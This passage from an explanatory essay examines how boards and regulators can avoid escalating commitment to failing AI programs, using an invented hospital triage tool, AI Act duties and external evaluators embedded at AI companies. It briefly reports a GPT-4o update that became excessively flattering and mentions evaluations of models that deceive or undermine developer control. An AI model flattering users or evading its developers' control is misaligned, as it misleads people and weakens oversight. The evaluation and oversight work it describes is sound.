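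No well-documented experiment appears to have shown AI advice changing people's decisions to continue a failing project. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) proposed a randomised experiment on this question but reported no results. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by von Weinrich, Schmidt and Flatten on how advice from algorithms affects escalation. For now, the case for AI advice as a remedy rests on experiments about other advisers and other decisions.

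Advice from people can increase or reduce escalation. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found that participants put more into a failing project when experts recommended continuing, and cut back when experts recommended withdrawing. They also note that experts' information is often biased towards continuing. An AI adviser that repeats the vendor's optimism could therefore make escalation worse.

*Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021) describes an experiment with 150 senior executives in which AI advice also affected choices about research investments, though not specifically about failing ones. In a field experiment described in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), bank customers followed investment advice more when a human adviser had worked on it with the AI, but not because they thought the advice was better. A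 board might likewise follow a model's analysis more readily when a finance director presents it, whatever the quality of the analysis.

People can also rate AI advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, some after talking with ChatGPT and some after talking with another person. They rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy, but also more sycophantic, and neither adviser changed how much they gave. Donations depend on personal values, so evidence about missed heart attacks might well have more effect.

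The timing of advice probably matters. Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, studied people who reacted too little to new financial information, as overseers do when they explain away bad results. Accurate advice from an algorithm reduced this error when it came before people made their own estimates. When it came afterwards, they stayed close to their first answers and did no better than people without advice. The officer who bought the triage tool formed an opinion of it long ago, so the model's analysis may help more if it goes to board members who have not yet made up their minds.

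The officer may also choose which answer the board sees. Language models can give different answers to the same question. If a model recommends expansion in 20% of runs, an officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such recommendation. The board can prevent this by having someone other than the officer write the question and by reading every answer.

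## Applying the evidence to reviews of AI deployments

Rules require some overseers of AI programs to reconsider running systems, and several AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their decisions. The evidence that either practice might reduce escalation comes from decisions that were not about AI.

### What the law requires of a running system

Under the European Union's AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk AI system must keep collecting data on how the system performs (Article 72). If the supplier has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system (Article 20). An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must monitor it too. If the organisation has reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the national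 authority (Article 26), which can order a correction or withdrawal.

The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI inside regulated products. A triage tool that also counts as a medical device may fall under the later date.

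The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before these duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. Installing an old triage tool in six more departments might not count as a design change, so a hospital could make its largest expansion of the tool without coming under the duties. However, the Act's 2024 text sets a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

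The duty to suspend also applies only when there is danger, so a hospital would have no legal reason to stop using a tool that sorts patients no better than nurses do and costs three times as much. The hospital must first judge whether it has reason to see a risk, so an officer who explains away a bad audit may also conclude that the duty does not apply.

In the United States, Vought's memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies covers poor performance as well as danger. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had 365 days from April 2025 to document that they complied. The National Law Review explains that agencies must stop or pause any high-impact system that does not meet these practices.

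An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice after deciding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The second ground could become easier to meet as a program grows, because an agency that has dismantled its old process may no longer be able to do critical work without the AI. Agencies must report waivers to the White House budget office and publish them with a justification, so outsiders can at least see which practices an agency has waived.

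Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. These records are a poor measure of escalation, because an agency with no waivers may have good systems or may have judged its bad ones too generously. To find out which, someone outside the agency would have to reassess a sample of the systems it kept.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI developers also make expansion decisions about their own AI programs, for example when a company lets a new model do more of the research behind the next one. Many of the people making these decisions have spent years on the technology.

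METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's decisions under two sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written under the earlier terms, was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees office space, equipment and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic now cannot veto METR's findings. The company can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them.

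In METR's first assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators stated their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

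The evaluators also disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An informed outsider makes it harder for an overseer to avoid acting on a threshold by denying that a program has reached it.

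Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company. Anthropic has also compared the METR team to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said the company would work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable.

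Transluce's staff have six weeks to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and some of the company's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff but does not pay them, and it decides on any requests for more access. Transluce can publish those requests and whether OpenAI granted them. It can't publish results about internal-only models, but the complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since 2024, that committee has had the authority to delay a model's release.

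*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a six-person Apollo team that is inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that bar OpenAI from redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz likens Goodfire's role to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

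In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman might have learned of staff doubts about the scheme's legality by speaking freely with staff.

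The table compares what these arrangements give to outsiders, along with the legal rules.

| Arrangement | Information | Public voice | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Access like that of the company's own risk assessors | Publishes without a veto, but with redactions | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and records, and approved employees | Two reports, with redactions | None |
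| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and some internal tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | None, but the full report goes to a board committee that can delay releases |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Suppliers and users must report risks to the authority | Depends on the authority | The authority can order a withdrawal |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Published inventories and waivers | Anyone can comment on what agencies publish | Stays with the agency |

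Experiments on unequal information give some reason to expect that the first column matters by itself, since an executive cannot easily conceal a failure from someone who reads the same reports. But an executive who sincerely misreads the evidence may keep misreading it even with an evaluator nearby.

### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and control over the general pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

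Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version of the waiting period that its CEO, Amodei, proposes for the law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on improving later models. That wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The legal wait Amodei proposes is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

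A waiting period gives people time to find problems, but nobody has to make a decision when it ends. If a company must wait 60 days and may then proceed whatever it has learned, a committed executive can treat the wait as a formality. The waiting period would work more like a stop criterion if the company named in advance the test results that would prevent it from proceeding, and someone else judged whether those results had occurred.

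The length also limits what evaluators can learn. A six-week assessment like Transluce's would fit into 60 days but not into 14, and a four-month one like Apollo's would not fit into 90. Evaluators who start while a model is still in training would need less time at the end, which is one advantage of having them already on site.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (getting it to behave as its developers intend), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company would postpone training further if necessary. Unlike the 14-day wait, this delay had a purpose, and people could check at the end whether it had been achieved, but the company that wanted to train the model also decided when it was ready.

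### Keeping a way back

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how much easier it is to stop when the old system still works. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model had become excessively flattering. The company's tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. By Sunday OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

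Withdrawing the faulty update was easy because OpenAI had kept the earlier version and could run it on the same computers. The switch didn't require a long outage while engineers rebuilt ChatGPT, so nobody could cite one as a reason to keep the update.

The decision was also easy because the update was only days old, the faults were obvious to anyone who opened the app, and restoring the old version did not end a program that someone had promised the public. The episode can't show whether OpenAI would have acted as quickly after two years of spending on the update.

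The hospital could require the triage tool's vendor to keep the previous version available. That would help after a bad update, but not if every version misses the same patients. So the hospital also needs a way to sort patients without the tool, and staff who have used that method recently.

Suppose the hospital runs one shift a week on the old method. This costs $150,000 a year and reduces the exit cost from $2 million to $200,000. Over two years the hospital would spend $300,000 and save $1.8 million if it stopped, so the weekly shift is worth its cost if the chance of stopping is above one in six. The fallback also changes how the board's options compare. Expanding, at −$250,000, looked far better than stopping at −$2 million, but with the fallback, stopping comes to −$200,000. Expansion would then no longer look cheaper, even in a proposal that left out the option of holding.

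### A review for the triage tool

The hospital could combine these ideas in one procedure. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the triage example.

Before the launch, the board sets a target that the tool must miss no more than 2% of urgent cases over the first year. The officer who wants to buy the tool can advise on the number, but she can't set or change it. Specialists who do not work on the program count the misses by checking which patients turned out to need urgent care.

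The period over which misses are counted matters as much as the percentage allowed, because a good tool can easily breach a quarterly limit by chance. Over a year with 1,600 urgent patients and a limit of 32 misses, a tool that misses 1.5% in the long run would have only about a 5% chance of breaching the limit, while one that misses 3% would have about a 99% chance. But a bad tool could harm patients for a year before the annual count revealed the problem. The board therefore asks for an investigation after any bad quarter and uses the annual count to decide whether to expand the tool's use.

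At the end of the year, the specialists find 41 misses. The officer points out that 14 of them came from a ward that entered arrival times in the wrong field until October. Without those 14, the tool would seem to have met its target, with 27 misses.

She may be right about the cause. But if the board removes cases after seeing the result, she can keep looking for excuses to remove more until the tool passes, and some of the 14 patients might have had the wrong score anyway. The board records a missed target and will test the October correction on new patients. If the ward's data caused the trouble, there should be fewer misses among them under the same limit.

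The board then asks for a recommendation from a woman who oversees AI at a neighbouring hospital. She had no part in the purchase and has no strong preference among the competing tools. She receives the error reports directly, along with a written list of known faults and recent fixes. The first page of her file omits the $8 million, which could influence even an outsider. If she thinks the spending is relevant to the tool's prospects, she can ask what it bought.

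Her terms are based partly on those of the AI evaluators. She can request any record, and her report will list any she does not receive. If she estimates a 25% chance that expansion would succeed, the board can compare that with the break-even chance of 27%. The two figures are too close to support a confident decision, which is a reason to gather more evidence before spending $3 million.

The board votes on expanding and stopping separately, and holds the program at its present size if neither wins a majority. Suppose four of the nine members want to expand, three want to hold and two want to stop. If the board could choose only between expanding and stopping, the three who want to hold might vote to expand to avoid the exit cost, and expansion would pass seven to two. With separate votes, expansion gets four votes and stopping gets two, so the program stays at its present size.

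A hold lasts six months, and then the board must vote again. Without an end date, a hold could leave the decision open indefinitely, as when New York's chatbot stayed in beta testing with no date for a decision. If the tool appears to be endangering patients, the hospital suspends it and uses the fallback without waiting for the next vote.

Finally, the board publishes a page that gives the target, the result and its reason for continuing. In this case the board would state that the tool missed 41 urgent patients against a limit of 32, that the hospital had corrected one ward's data in October, and that it would not expand the tool before counting another six months of cases. It would also give the new limit and name the person who would count the cases. A later board would find it harder to claim that the target had always been provisional.

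The weekly shift on the old method mainly tests whether the fallback still works. It would cover fewer than 80 urgent patients a year, too few to show whether nurses working alone miss 2% or 3% of them. To find out whether the tool is better than the nurses, the hospital would need a larger comparison, such as one in which a department uses the tool on randomly chosen shifts.

No study has tested the procedure as a whole. The table separates what researchers have found elsewhere from the parts that remain guesses.

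| Step | Evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Dated targets that others set before launch | Rules set by others reduced escalation among senior executives, and minimum targets worked in Simonson and Staw's experiment | Whether such rules spare AI programs that deserve to continue |
| Separate votes on expanding and stopping, with holding as the alternative | People escalated less when researchers drew attention to alternatives | The voting rule |
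| A reviewer with no stake | Successors are often less committed, but results are mixed and some stop too early | Choosing reviewers by their earlier ratings, and leaving past spending off the first page |
| A tested fallback | OpenAI restored an earlier model within days | Whether a lower exit cost reduces escalation in a hospital |
| A published reason for a missed target | Leaders who had publicly pledged to change course kept people's trust | Whether publication changes the decision |

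Publishing the officer's reason is the remedy with the weakest support. The evidence for process accountability did not hold up, and public statements can make it harder for the person who makes them to change course, as Tudge's praise for Robodebt seems to have done. Publishing the target before the launch is safer, because an officer who acts on it is then keeping a promise. Explaining the decision afterwards still helps the next reviewer, even if it does not change the officer's mind.

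### Delay and lost benefits

A review delays the benefits of a good tool for departments that do not yet have it. Some urgent patients might receive the wrong priority while the board waits for another six months of data. In the earlier example, waiting a year to learn whether the tool's fault was fixable was worth $975,000. If the wait also reduced the return on a successful expansion from $11 million to $10 million, waiting would still be worth $750,000.

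The result is different when the tool is already likely to succeed. Suppose expansion has either a 90% or a 70% chance of success, with each equally likely. The board should expand in both cases, so waiting a year can't improve its decision. Expanding now would be worth $5.8 million on average, compared with $5 million after waiting. A hospital should therefore save the full review for programs where its findings could change the board's vote, and let the others expand with ordinary monitoring.

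The board does not always have to delay expanding a doubtful program, because a trial in one new department can bring some of the benefit early. But it should set the trial's end date and target before the trial starts, because without them the trial is no different from an expansion.

### Rivals who do not wait

AI developers have a stronger reason than hospitals to fear delay. Lotz quotes Amodei's remark that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-week delay could erase much of a company's lead. Unlike a sunk cost, that loss is still in the future, and a fresh assessment should include it. But it can also become an excuse for never delaying, since a company in a close race can always point to a rival.

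A law that makes every American company wait would remove much of this disadvantage at home, but Chinese developers would not have to obey it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That reply depends on the size of the lead, which can change, so a legal wait could include a date for reconsidering its length, as a hospital's hold does.

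In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should police themselves at all. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race whose speed Amodei wanted to control, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might gain from rules that hold its competitors back. This is a reason to examine who sets and applies the rules, but a delay could be a good idea even if the company proposing it would benefit.

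Hospitals seldom face this kind of race. A patient with chest pain goes to the nearest emergency department, whether or not another hospital has newer software. If an officer argues that the hospital must expand its AI program because neighbouring hospitals are expanding theirs, the board can ask what the hospital would lose by waiting until the others have found the software's faults.

### Reviewers who know too little

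An outsider may understand the program less well than the people who run it, and this problem is greatest for advanced AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of outsiders "auditing" safety, because companies rarely make standard claims that anyone could check and there is no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control. Even with access to private data, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

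A reviewer can also test the wrong thing. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the software around a model can make a weak model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may misjudge the whole system. A reviewer of the triage tool could make the same mistake by testing it on tidy old records, when in practice it receives late and incomplete ones.

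One reply is to give reviewers more access, not to do without them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model come too late, because some serious risks arise while a company is developing the model or using it internally. Apollo sells its expertise in such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but similar reasoning supports letting a hospital's reviewer see error reports all year instead of a summary before the vote.

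The hospital's reviewer also has an easier question to answer, because specialists can usually establish whether a patient needed urgent care, while there is no agreed test for whether a future model will escape human control. If she can't check something, she can say so in her report. The Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt might have protected the scheme less if it had stated plainly that his office was relying on the departments' assurance.
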